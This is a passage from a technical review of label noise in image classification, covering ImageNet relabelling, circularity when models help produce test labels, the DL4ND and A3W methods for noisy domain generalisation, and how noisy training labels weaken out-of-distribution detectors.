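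With the original single label, this loss would have pushed the barn score down even though the picture contained a barn. Because the procedure takes the maximum, it adds labels but never removes one, so it helps more with missing labels than with wrong ones. If an annotator had called the ox a bison, for example, "bison" would keep its value of 1.

In the training set, 20.5% of images have two or more labels with a probability of at least 0.5. The supplement to *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* describes a quality check in which one reviewer examined 250 validation images. In a group of 50 images where the method had added labels to an existing human-checked set, 74% of the added labels were correct. Most errors occurred when the method gave an object outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes the name of the nearest class, such as "teddy bear" for other stuffed toys.

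### Gains and untested shifts

Chen and colleagues trained five networks from scratch on the new labels and compared them with versions trained on the original labels. They trained the original-label versions of the two ResNets themselves but used released versions of the three vision transformers (ViTs). The table gives the change in percentage points. ReaL is a set of human-checked labels for the ImageNet validation images, with any valid class counted as correct. Like COCO, Pascal VOC is a collection of everyday scenes, and the columns for both give the change in mean average precision (mAP) after further training on each collection.

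| Network | Validation, original labels | ReaL | ImageNet-V2 | COCO | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| ResNet-101 | +0.9 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
| ViT-small | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +4.2 | +2.3 |
| ViT-base | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| ViT-large | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

The two larger vision transformers gained only 0.2 to 0.3 points on ImageNet-V2, which is 20 to 30 images in a set of 10,000 and could easily be chance. On the same test set, a ResNet-50 scored 67.3% with ReLabel and 67.4% with the multi-label version. The improvements on COCO and VOC are more consistent, but they measure how well a network adapts to a new task with new labels, not OOD generalisation.

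ImageNet-V2 is also a mild shift, and Chen and colleagues did not test drawings, renditions, corrupted images or ImageNet-A. They note that the new labels made the networks' features more varied, which earlier research had linked to better results on unfamiliar data. More varied features are weak evidence of such a benefit, because label noise in pre-training also spread features over more directions, but accuracy on shifted images fell.

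Part of the benefit may come from copying DINOv3, a problem shared with Machine Vision Therapy. The region classifier was 84.7% accurate when applied to whole validation images. Accuracy on the original validation labels rose for the three networks that started well below this level, but not for ViT-base and ViT-large, which started at 83.7% and 84.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the larger networks needed longer training or different settings. Training the same networks on DINOv3's soft labels for whole images would help decide between these explanations.

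### Missing test labels and the drop on ImageNet-V2

Test images have missing labels too, and these can make a classifier look less robust than it is. A classifier that always names an object in the picture would be marked wrong half the time when two valid objects are equally prominent and the test accepts only one. If 15% of the original images and 48% of the new ones contained such pairs, its measured accuracy would fall from 92.5% to 76%, even though all its answers were correct.

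ReaL's annotators found at least two relevant classes in nearly 15% of the validation images, and annotators in a similar project found several valid labels for 47.9% of the images in ImageNet-V2. Objects in real images are seldom equally prominent, however. The next table uses Chen and colleagues' results for networks trained on the original labels. It compares the drop in accuracy from the validation images to V2 when only one label counts as correct and when any valid label does.

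| Network | Validation to V2, one label | Drop | Validation to V2, any valid label | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2% to 66.1% | 12.1 | 84.1% to 78.2% | 5.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.3% to 68.2% | 11.1 | 84.7% to 80.0% | 4.7 |
| ViT-small | 81.4% to 70.7% | 10.7 | 87.0% to 83.1% | 3.9 |
| ViT-base | 83.7% to 73.6% | 10.1 | 88.2% to 85.8% | 2.4 |
| ViT-large | 84.6% to 74.7% | 9.9 | 88.6% to 87.1% | 1.5 |

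With complete labels, about half of ResNet-50's drop disappears, and most of ViT-large's. The best network seems to lose almost as much as the worst when each image has a single label, but its drop is a quarter as large with complete labels. DINOv3 and other 2025 models still lose 7 points on V2, and part of that loss may likewise be correct answers counted as errors.

The corrected drops could be too small, however, because different people labelled the two sets using different procedures. ReaL's annotators never looked at 25,111 validation images, because the proposing models' predictions all matched the original label. Kisel and colleagues labelled validation images from 625 classes more thoroughly and found that 37.9% had multiple valid classes, a far higher share than in ReaL. Their selection left out most wildlife, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference in multi-object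 pictures between V2 and the validation set may be smaller than the two projects' labels indicate. If V2's annotators accepted more labels per picture, the any-label scores overstate performance on V2.

Wrong test labels can also mislead researchers who tune a model. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tested different descriptions of each class with SigLIP 2. For "polecat", the best description was "a origami polecat", with 84% accuracy against 52% for the runner-up. ImageNet has no origami polecats, and only 32% of its polecat pictures have the right label.

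Removing doubtful images differs from correcting their labels. When Volkov and colleagues kept only the 73% of validation images whose labels annotators agreed on, a CLIP model's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 87.1%. They caution against comparing the two scores because images that people agree on are also easier. The models' ranking can also change. SigLIP 2 led OpenCLIP by 0.6 points on the full set but trailed by 0.4 on the cleaner one.

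### Corrected labels and multimodal models

Correcting the test labels changes measured accuracy more for some models than for others. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, the accuracy of the multimodal language model PaliGemma 2 rose by 10.8 points, from 37.1% to 47.9%. LLaVA-OneVision gained 8.6 points, GPT-4o gained 6.0 and SigLIP 2 gained 3.0. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.4 points, and EVA-02 lost 0.1.

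EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7 after relabelling, probably because a classifier trained on ImageNet also learns its annotators' labelling habits. If annotators called most domestic ferrets "black-footed ferret" in both the training and validation sets, a network could score well by repeating the mistake, while a multimodal model that correctly identified a domestic ferret would be marked wrong. The original labels therefore exaggerated the lead of ImageNet-trained classifiers, though they did not create all of it.

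Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct on the roughly 4.3% of images that showed none of ImageNet's classes, which inflates the gains. This rule may account for up to 4.3 points of any model's improvement. It helps multimodal models more than ImageNet-trained classifiers if the latter had already matched more of the original labels on those images.

### Models that help to write their own test

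Relabelling tens of thousands of images by hand is slow, so models usually help produce the corrected test labels. This makes the process partly circular, because a model can score better when the test labels include its own suggestions or those of a similar model.

Model errors can affect the new labels through the choice of candidates. For ReaL, researchers used six models to propose labels, and annotators voted on an average of seven or eight proposals per image. An object that no model detected had little chance of being listed. When all six models agreed with a wrong original label, nobody checked it. Models trained on the same labels can easily share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent judgments would be.

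People may also accept a plausible suggestion they would not have come up with. Kisel and colleagues' annotators saw 20 model predictions for each image, which helped them remember 1,000 class names but could have influenced their choices. In a second round, annotators reviewed 2,972 images whose original label had been rejected in the first round. They saw anonymous suggestions from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 beside the original and first-round labels, and in about half of the disputed cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the first-round labels.

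GPT-4o's measured accuracy on these images then rose from about 34% to 55%. Some of the increase surely reflects real corrections, since the annotators did not know which suggestion came from a model and often rejected GPT-4o's. But the second round allowed GPT-4o's suggestions to change the labels in its favour, a chance most of its competitors did not have. A fairer design would include plausible wrong suggestions to measure how often annotators accept them, or take suggestions only from models outside the comparison. The gains of up to 10.8 points come from the first-round labels, so the second round did not affect them.

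The circularity is greatest when models' votes also determine which models to trust. In *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025) combined several vision-language models, label-cleaning tools and the original labels to relabel six test sets, including ImageNet. On 100 images from each set, they provisionally treated any class with enough votes as correct. They then weighted each labeller's votes on the remaining images by how well it had agreed with those provisional labels. If three models mistake a wolf for a husky and three votes are enough, "husky" is treated as correct, and a labeller that correctly chose "wolf" loses influence.

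The original ImageNet labels had an estimated accuracy of 0.569, while three vision-language models scored 0.793 to 0.858. Much of this difference may come from the formula, which measures the share of the provisional labels that each source recovers. If every image has two provisional labels, a source that gives one label per image can score at most 0.5, even if that label is always right. Pang and colleagues did have people check the final labels, which is a better test than agreement among the models. They also noticed that the models seldom answered "none". For example, Qwen chose "reel" for an image of a porcupine when all the classes offered were unrelated.

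Expert labels provide a check that depends less on the models. Kisel and colleagues tested classifiers on 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. The original labels were right for only 70.4% of them. EVA-02 beat the largest SigLIP 2 model by 73.6% to 67.9% on the original labels, but SigLIP 2 led by 91.8% to 80.5% on the expert's. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3%. The set is small and covers some of ImageNet's worst-labelled classes, but the results suggest that the larger gains for multimodal and image-text models do not come only from the models' own label suggestions.

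## Telling label errors from domain differences

Cleaning methods are more likely to wrongly flag an unusual image as mislabelled when the training images come from several domains, such as photographs, sketches and clip art. If most of the shirts in a training set are photographs, a correctly labelled sketch of a shirt lies far from them in the network's feature space. A cleaning method may then discard or relabel the sketch, removing variety that would help the classifier recognise shirts in a new style.

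Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) study this problem in *Noise-Aware Generalization* by training on several domains with noisy labels. They measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy on new images from the training domains and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on a domain left out of training. All the classes are known. Their method, DL4ND ("domain labels for noise detection"), uses a record of each image's domain.

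### Overlapping distances

Wang and colleagues first demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30 or 45 degrees, treating each angle as a domain. They flipped 30% of the labels within easily confused pairs, such as 4 and 9. Before training, the features of one digit at different angles were further apart (a distance of 0.03) than those of 4s and 9s at the same angle (0.01). After training, the distance between angles was smaller (0.12) than the distance between 4s and 9s (0.20), but the ranges still overlapped. Some 4s mislabelled "9" were closer to the typical 9 than real 9s at other angles were, so no single distance threshold could separate label errors from rotations.

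Images in the overlap can help determine a classifier's boundary. Wang and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, and found that more than 20% of those examples lay in the overlap.

Real datasets also mix label errors with domain differences. VLCS, one of the DomainBed benchmarks, combines four photograph datasets that share five classes. Wang and colleagues inspected its images and counted the labels that did not match the content.

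| Source of the photographs | Images | Labels judged wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 1,415 | 1 | 0.1% |
| VOC2007 | 3,376 | 479 | 14% |
| SUN09 | 3,286 | 1,402 | 43% |
| LabelMe | 2,659 | 1,589 | 60% |

Many of these labels are more incomplete than wrong. For example, a LabelMe street scene labelled "person" may show several cars as well as a few tiny figures. As with ImageNet, such errors in the test images make accuracy harder to interpret.

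### Why a simple combination can fail

Domain generalisation methods train on several domains to do well on an unseen one. An obvious approach is to combine one with a method for noisy labels, as Wang and colleagues did by pairing UNICON, a noisy-label method, with two domain generalisation methods, SAGM and SWAD. SAGM looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, and SWAD averages the weights from many points in training. Besides VLCS, they used CHAMMI-CP, a set of microscope images in which the classifier identifies the treatment that cells received and the domains are different experimental runs. Some treated cells do not react and look like untreated ones, which makes their labels misleading.

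| Method | VLCS, ID | VLCS, OOD | CHAMMI-CP, ID | CHAMMI-CP, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 84.6% | 77.1% | 42.5% |
| UNICON | 89.9% | 84.0% | 76.7% | 42.0% |
| SAGM and SWAD | 91.4% | 87.7% | 78.3% | 41.5% |
| SAGM, SWAD and UNICON | 87.8% | 82.8% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| The same, with UNICON balanced across domains | 89.3% | 86.8% | 77.0% | 46.3% |
| SAGM, SWAD and DL4ND | 91.9% | 88.6% | 76.6% | 47.3% |

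On VLCS, the combination with UNICON did worse than either part alone. UNICON selected mostly LabelMe images as clean and flagged most of SUN09 as noisy. Wang and colleagues counted the most label errors in LabelMe, so UNICON seems to have selected the domain that was easier to learn, not the one with better labels.

Making UNICON relabel the same share of every domain prevented this imbalance and recovered 4.0 points of OOD accuracy on VLCS, but accuracy was still below that of SAGM and SWAD without UNICON. On the cell images, the balanced version worked nearly as well as DL4ND.

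Some simple combinations do work. Early-learning regularisation, from Liu and colleagues, discourages a network from departing from its earlier predictions and does not divide the images into clean and noisy sets. Adding it to SWAD raised OOD accuracy on VLCS from 86.2% to 87.9%, but adding it to ERM++, an improved recipe for ordinary training, lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.4%.

### How DL4ND compares images

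DL4ND relabels suspect images, without discarding or reweighting any:

1. Train the network briefly on all the images with their recorded labels, stopping before it memorises many errors.
2. Split the images by loss into two groups, much as TURN does, and treat the low-loss group as correctly labelled.
3. For each class in each domain, average the features of the low-loss images. This gives one average for photographed shirts, another for sketched shirts, and so on.
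4. Compare each high-loss image with the averages from every domain except its own, and give it the class with the smallest average distance.
5. Continue training with the new labels, using any domain generalisation method.

If $f(x)$ is the feature vector of an image from domain $i$, $\mu_{c,k}$ is the average for class $c$ in domain $k$, and there are $m$ training domains, the new label is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq i} d\big(f(x),\mu_{c,k}\big)$$

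where $d$ is the cosine distance, or one minus the cosine similarity. An unusual image keeps its recorded label if that class is still the nearest.

In an invented example, the features have five parts: shirt shape, suit shape, hanger, pencil lines and flat clip-art colours. Photographed shirts usually hang on hangers and average (1, 0, 2, 0, 0), while photographed suits are worn by people and average (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The sketches and clip art show no hangers. Sketched shirts average (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and sketched suits (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), while clip-art shirts average (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and clip-art suits (0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

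The next two images are both labelled "shirt". The first is a photograph of a suit on a hanger, with features (0, 1, 2, 0, 0), so its label is wrong. The second is a sketch of a shirt, with features (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), so its label is correct.

| Distance to the average of | Suit on a hanger, labelled "shirt" | Sketch of a shirt, labelled "shirt" |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed shirts | 0.20 | 0.68 |
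| Photographed suits | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Sketched shirts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sketched suits | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Clip-art shirts | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Clip-art suits | 0.68 | 1.00 |

A filter that measures distance from photographed shirts would keep the mislabelled suit, whose distance is 0.20, and reject the correctly labelled sketch, whose distance is 0.68. Comparing the suit only with other photographs would also leave its label as "shirt". DL4ND compares the suit with the drawings. Its average distance there is 1.00 from shirts and 0.68 from suits, so DL4ND changes the label to "suit". The sketch's average distance in the other two domains is 0.59 from shirts and 1.00 from suits, so its label stays the same.

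The correction works because the hanger, a spurious cue, appears only in the photographs. If clip-art shirts also had hangers, with an average of (1, 0, 2, 0, 1), the suit's distance from them would fall to 0.27. Its average distance from shirts would then be 0.63, less than the 0.68 for suits, so the wrong label would remain.

Wang and colleagues present the comparison rule as a theorem that they derive from the assumption that an image lies closer to the average of its class than to the average of its domain. The theorem does not follow from this assumption, because an image can satisfy the assumption and still be closest to the average of another class. The evidence for DL4ND therefore comes from its experiments.

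On the rotated digits, relabelling raised the share of correct labels from 75.7% to 98.1% and OOD accuracy from 87.9% to 97.8%. This is an easy test, since a modest rotation leaves the shape of a digit intact.

### Gains on unseen domains

The next table gives OOD accuracy on six larger datasets. The first three already contain label errors. In the others, Wang and colleagues flipped labels from one class to a particular other class, often a similar one, such as from "pencil" to "pen". TerraIncognita contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

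| Dataset and noise | SAGM | SAGM with DL4ND | ERM++ | ERM++ with DL4ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS, existing errors | 87.2% | 88.4% | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| PACS, existing errors | 85.3% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| CHAMMI-CP, existing errors | 41.2% | 46.6% | 44.6% | 44.3% |
| OfficeHome, 20% | 64.0% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 68.6% |
| OfficeHome, 40% | 52.0% | 55.0% | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| TerraIncognita, 20% | 40.4% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 43.2% |
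| TerraIncognita, 40% | 30.9% | 32.8% | 30.6% | 37.5% |
| DomainNet, 40% | 26.9% | 35.6% | 28.9% | 36.2% |

DL4ND improved 14 of the 16 results, by 0.9 to 8.7 points. The two exceptions both used ERM++, one on the cell images and the other on TerraIncognita with 20% noise. Even where DL4ND helped, much of the loss from noise remained. On OfficeHome, adding 40% noise lowered SAGM's score by 17.1 points from 69.1%, and DL4ND recovered 3.0 of those points.

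The largest gains came with 60% uniform noise on OfficeHome, where DL4ND raised OOD accuracy by 9.4 to 12.3 points for three training methods. Uniform errors are probably easier to correct because a randomly mislabelled image seldom resembles the class it was assigned.

OOD accuracy sometimes improved while ID accuracy fell. With SAGM and SWAD on the cell images, DL4ND raised accuracy by 5.8 points on unseen experimental runs but lowered it by 1.7 points on familiar ones.

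The results also depend on when the relabelling is done. On PACS, relabelling after 600 or 1,000 training steps raised SAGM's OOD accuracy by more than 3 points, but relabelling after 300 steps lowered it slightly. On TerraIncognita with 20% noise, relabelling after 1,200 steps gained about 3 points, while relabelling after 1,000 or 1,500 steps gained about one point or less. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the time with a validation set, but ID accuracy on TerraIncognita was nearly the same for all three times (77.1% to 77.4%), so validation images from the training domains would not have identified the best one.

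### Which parts of the method help

Wang and colleagues also changed one part of DL4ND at a time. These results are for the version with SAGM and SWAD.

| Version | VLCS, ID | VLCS, OOD | CHAMMI-CP, ID | CHAMMI-CP, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DL4ND | 91.9% | 88.6% | 76.6% | 47.3% |
| Discarding images instead of relabelling them | 88.5% | 87.2% | 70.9% | 47.2% |
| Comparing within each domain | 88.6% | 87.8% | 68.5% | 49.0% |
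| Averages that include high-loss images | 88.2% | 87.0% | 73.6% | 45.8% |

Comparing across domains, the central idea, improved OOD accuracy by only 0.8 points on VLCS. On the cell images, comparing within each domain gave better OOD accuracy, by 1.7 points, and by 3.0 with ERM++. Cross-domain comparison improved ID accuracy much more. It also made the corrections more accurate. On TerraIncognita with 40% noise, 74.3% of the relabelled images received the right class, versus 64.3% with within-domain comparison.

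Similarly, relabelling images instead of discarding them helped mainly on familiar domains, adding 3.4 and 5.7 points of ID accuracy but only 1.4 and 0.1 points of OOD accuracy. With ERM++ on the cell images, discarding gave slightly better OOD accuracy. On these two datasets, discarding the suspect images therefore harmed robustness less than the example of the sketched shirt might suggest.

### What DL4ND requires

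DL4ND compares images across domains, so it needs at least two domains and must know which one each training image belongs to. A hospital may record which scanner made each image, but a collection gathered from the web may not separate photographs from drawings. Each class also needs enough reliable images in the other domains. SUN09 has only 31 dog pictures, and Wang and colleagues judged 25 of them mislabelled, so its average for dogs would be based on very few correctly labelled images.

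DL4ND never checks the labels of low-loss images, which is a more basic weakness. In the invented example, the network might quickly learn that hangers go with shirts. The mislabelled suit would then have a low loss, so it would keep its wrong label and distort the average for photographed shirts. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) found a similar failure in methods that split losses into two groups. When corruption made a wrong label plausible for an image, the network fitted that label as easily as a correct one, and the two groups merged.

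DL4ND uses the features of the network it is training, so it does not need a separate relabelling model. Wang and colleagues avoided multimodal models partly because these take three-channel colour images, while the cell images have up to five channels. They also cite evidence that multimodal models do well on VLCS and OfficeHome largely because the models' training data overlap with the test images. The same concern applies to Machine Vision Therapy's results on DomainBed.

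### Other tests on unseen domains

A method can also reduce the influence of suspect images without relabelling them or needing domain labels to find them. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization*, use CLIP's text vector for each class name as a fixed reference point for every domain. Their method, A3W, learns to map image features into the same space and gives each image in a training batch the weight

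$$w_i = \frac{e^{\tau s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the mapped image and the text for its recorded class. With $\tau = 10$, the best setting in their tests, an image with a similarity of 0.8 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with 0.6. A correctly labelled sketch may lose some of its influence but stays in the training set.

With 25% of the labels flipped at random, A3W beat the best of five other methods by 4.2 to 10.6 points of out-of-distribution accuracy on five datasets. The largest gain was on pictures of car interiors, whose class names were descriptive phrases such as "child in convertible car seat".

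The reweighting explains only a small part of this lead. When Dai and colleagues gave all images equal weight, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.4 points. They did not compare A3W with any method designed for noisy labels. They also used a fifth of the test domain's images to choose the settings, so that domain was not entirely unseen.

A strong training recipe may achieve as much as A3W. ERM++, the best recipe without SEPL in Lu and Wang's experiments, scored 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than A3W on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome at the same noise rate. The two studies are not directly comparable, because ordinary training also scored 2 to 6 points higher in Lu and Wang's experiments than in the A3W study.

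Lu and Wang also tested SEPL on medical images with 25% of the labels flipped. They divided skin images into domains by the patient's age, and body scans by viewing direction. Compared with ERM++, SEPL raised OOD accuracy from 67.2% to 69.5% on the skin images and from 72.8% to 75.5% on the scans, about twice its gain on the standard benchmarks. The six methods they compared besides SEPL and ERM++ all did worse than ordinary training on both sets. Without a run on clean labels, it is unclear whether the noise caused this. Because SEPL treats uncertain predictions as a sign of wrong labels, it too could mistake an unusual style for a label error.

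Handling noisy labels has also helped outside classification. The method in *See Through the Noise* (2026), which estimates where a person is looking, improved results on unseen domains without losing accuracy on familiar ones. *EReLiFM* (2025) considers a harder problem, in which the training labels are noisy and the unseen domain also contains unknown classes.

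## Label noise and the detection of unfamiliar images

DL4ND and A3W are meant to help a classifier recognise known classes in a new style. A deployed classifier also receives images of unknown classes, and it gives each one a known label unless a detector flags it. Most detectors rely on the classifier's outputs or features, so wrong training labels can weaken out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as well as accuracy.

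### Three scores for unfamiliarity

A post-hoc detector computes a score from a finished classifier, with no further training. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's confidence in its top class:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

A low value marks the image as unfamiliar. The energy score instead uses the raw class scores $z_k$, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

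$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1, and a high energy marks the image as unfamiliar.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, while the energy also depends on their overall level. If one image has raw scores of 10, 4 and 2 for three classes and another has 6, 0 and −2, the top probability is 99.7% for both, but the energies are −10.0 and −6.0. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) reports a real case where a familiar image and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, were much easier to separate.

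A distance score ignores the class scores and compares the image's features with those of the training images. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, use a common version. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector and $u(x) = h(x)/\|h(x)\|$ is the same vector scaled to length one, the score is

$$d(x) = \|u(x) - u_{(k)}\|$$

where $u_{(k)}$ belongs to the $k$-th nearest training image. For example, the distance is 0.2 if the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.98, and 1 if it is 0.5. Taking the 50th neighbour, say, instead of the nearest prevents one odd training image from making an unfamiliar picture look familiar. Another detector, the Mahalanobis distance, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and measures how far the image lies from the closest one.

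Label noise may affect these scores to different degrees. If annotators often confuse trucks with automobiles, a network may give a clear photograph of a truck a probability of 0.55 for truck and 0.45 for automobile. The photograph's MSP is then as low as that of many unfamiliar images, but its features may still lie close to those of many training images of trucks, however those images were labelled.

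### A test with 396 classifiers

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how much label noise harms 20 post-hoc detectors. They trained three kinds of network on 22 sets of labels, using three random starts, and saved each network at its best validation accuracy and at the end of training, which produced 396 classifiers. Four of the label sets were clean, and six had real errors from CIFAR-10N, CIFAR-100N or Clothing1M. For each of those six, they made two artificial sets with the same noise rate, one with uniform noise and one with the same transition matrix as the real errors.

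The test images came from the known classes and from seven unfamiliar collections, including handwritten digits, satellite images and food. For each classifier and detector, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took the median AUROC over the seven collections.

The median AUROC across all the models fell by over 5% when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images had wrong labels. The table shows four of the detectors. Each figure comes from the best of 18 classifiers (three kinds of network, three random starts and two saved versions).

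| Training labels | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 91.3% | 91.3% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 9% human errors | 85.2% | 84.9% | 90.1% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | 82.5% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform noise | 80.1% | 77.4% | 84.1% | 89.2% |
| Clothing1M, clean | 77.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| Clothing1M, 38% sellers' errors | 66.0% | 76.3% | 85.5% | 91.0% |

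Noisy labels affected both distance scores less than MSP and energy. Only five of the 20 detectors reached 90% on any noisy set, and all five use features. Two of them are in the table. The third is a version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers of the network. The fourth, GRAM, checks whether features vary together as they did in training. The fifth, VIM, combines energy with a measure of how far the features depart from their main directions in training.

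These figures are optimistic, because a user who has no examples of the unfamiliar images cannot pick the best of 18 classifiers for detecting them. The choice of classifier matters most for GRAM and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector. They did best on an 18-layer ResNet, but often scored below 50% on the other two kinds of network. In the supplement by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, the multi-layer detector also ranks much lower by its average score over the seven collections than by its median, because it works well only on images that look very different from the training set.

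Uniform noise usually harmed detection most, although the Mahalanobis detector is an exception in the table. At the same noise rate, the three kinds of noise led to similar accuracy, so the difference in detection does not come simply from a worse classifier. Uniform noise makes a network less confident about every image. If 40% of all labels are wrong at random, a network that correctly estimates the probabilities of the recorded labels gives "truck" a probability of only 0.6, even for the clearest image of a truck. Human errors are concentrated in certain classes and images, so the network can stay confident about the rest.

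Early stopping helped almost all the detectors, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose the stopping point using clean validation labels, which a user may not have.

The Mahalanobis distance detector uses the average features of each class. It worked better when these averages came from the large, noisily labelled training set than from the small, clean validation set. An average over thousands of images is apparently still useful when many of the labels are wrong. GRAM did slightly better when set up with the clean images.

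The unfamiliar collections were mostly easy to distinguish from the training images, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also ran a harder test. They trained a 50-layer ResNet, pre-trained on ImageNet, on half the species in a set of bird photographs and tested whether it detected the other half as unfamiliar. They repeated the test with images of aircraft, split by aircraft model. Uniform label noise again pushed AUROC towards 50%, so pre-training did not remove the problem.

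### Errors that look like unknown classes

Much of the harm comes from images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. Many detectors give these images about the same scores as images of unknown classes. AUROC doesn't show this because it pools correctly and incorrectly classified images.

AUROC compares a random OOD image with a random ID image. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, it classifies the ID image correctly with probability $a$ and wrongly with probability $1-a$. Adding up the two cases gives

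$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

Here $\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}$ compares OOD images with only the correctly classified ID images, and $\text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$ compares them with only the misclassified ones. The equation is exact for a single OOD collection and for the mean over several, but not for the median.

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.92 on correctly classified images and 0.50, which is chance, on misclassified ones.

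| Accuracy | Part from correct images | Part from errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.874 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.736 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 0.552 | 0.200 | 0.75 |

The overall AUROC falls by 15 points between the first and last rows only because the share of errors changes. The detector works as well on each group in the last row as in the first.

The example is close to what Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found for MSP, which had a median AUROC of around 0.5 when separating misclassified images from images of unknown classes. Only GRAM, VIM and the two Mahalanobis detectors had a median of at least 0.6, and none of the other 16 exceeded 0.55. Even the nearest-neighbour score, one of the best overall, did poorly on this task.

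A drop in accuracy alone can therefore produce a drop in AUROC close to the measured one. In Al Azad and Ibrahim's experiments, a network was 93.3% accurate with the original CIFAR-10 labels and 80.8% accurate with the noisiest human labels. With the values in the example, the equation predicts that AUROC falls from 89.2% to 83.9%. The measured average AUROC for MSP fell from 90.1% to 85.5%.

Earlier research found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at OOD detection, which suggested that improving the classifier would be enough. According to the equation, part of this pattern could arise because a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors for the detector to confuse with unknown classes. The detector may be no better at telling the remaining errors apart from unknown classes. Across the 396 classifiers, accuracy had little or no correlation with AUROC on misclassified images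 for any of the detectors.

This confusion matters less when a person reviews every flagged image, because catching a misclassified truck is useful too. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 detectors were better at separating errors from correct predictions than at separating unknown classes from known ones. The confusion matters more when a model relabels the flagged images, because a misclassified truck needs a different label from the list, while a bear needs none if its class is not on the list. A low value of Machine Vision Therapy's combined score can mean either a wrong prediction or an unknown class.

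### How DivideMix corrects labels during training

If wrong labels cause the errors, a training method that corrects the labels might also improve detection. DivideMix is a widely used method of this kind. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, train two networks together, as follows:

1. Train both networks briefly on all the recorded labels, so that correctly labelled images tend to have a lower loss.
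2. For each network, fit two bell curves to the losses, as TURN does, and compute the probability $w$ that each image belongs to the low-loss curve. Images with $w$ of at least 0.5 usually count as clean.
3. Give each network's division of the images to the other network, so that a network does not keep confirming its own mistakes.
4. Blend the recorded label $y$ of each clean image with the network's prediction $p$, using $wy + (1-w)p$.
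5. Discard the labels of the other images and replace them with the average prediction of both networks over altered copies of the image.
6. Sharpen the new labels, which raises the largest probabilities and lowers the rest, then train on blends of pairs of images and their labels.

Suppose a picture labelled "wolf" has a $w$ of 0.8, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.7 to husky and 0.3 to wolf. The blended label is 86% wolf and 14% husky. Sharpening squares and rescales these values, making the label about 97% wolf. If $w$ were 0.2, DivideMix would not use the recorded label and would sharpen the average prediction instead. If that average were also 0.7 for husky and 0.3 for wolf, the sharpened label would be about 84% husky.

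The two curves can merge if annotators consistently mistake one class for another, because the networks quickly learn such errors. Li, Socher and Hoi delay this by penalising confident predictions during the brief first stage.

On CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise, DivideMix reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. Li, Socher and Hoi also tested a simpler version, in which one network divides its own data and trains on it with an existing method for partly labelled images. It reached 70.5%, so most of the gain came from separating the images and replacing the suspect labels. None of these tests included unknown classes.

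### Accurate learners that detect poorly

Feng, Sebe and colleagues recommend judging methods for noisy labels by out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as well as accuracy. They are especially concerned with training images that belong to none of the classes, such as a picture of a shoe in a dataset whose only labels are "shirt" and "coat". In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Peng, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared seven training methods on both measures: DivideMix, LongReMix, L2B, PSSCL, UNICON, RRL and ProMix. Most of these methods select images whose labels are probably right, fix wrong labels, or do both.

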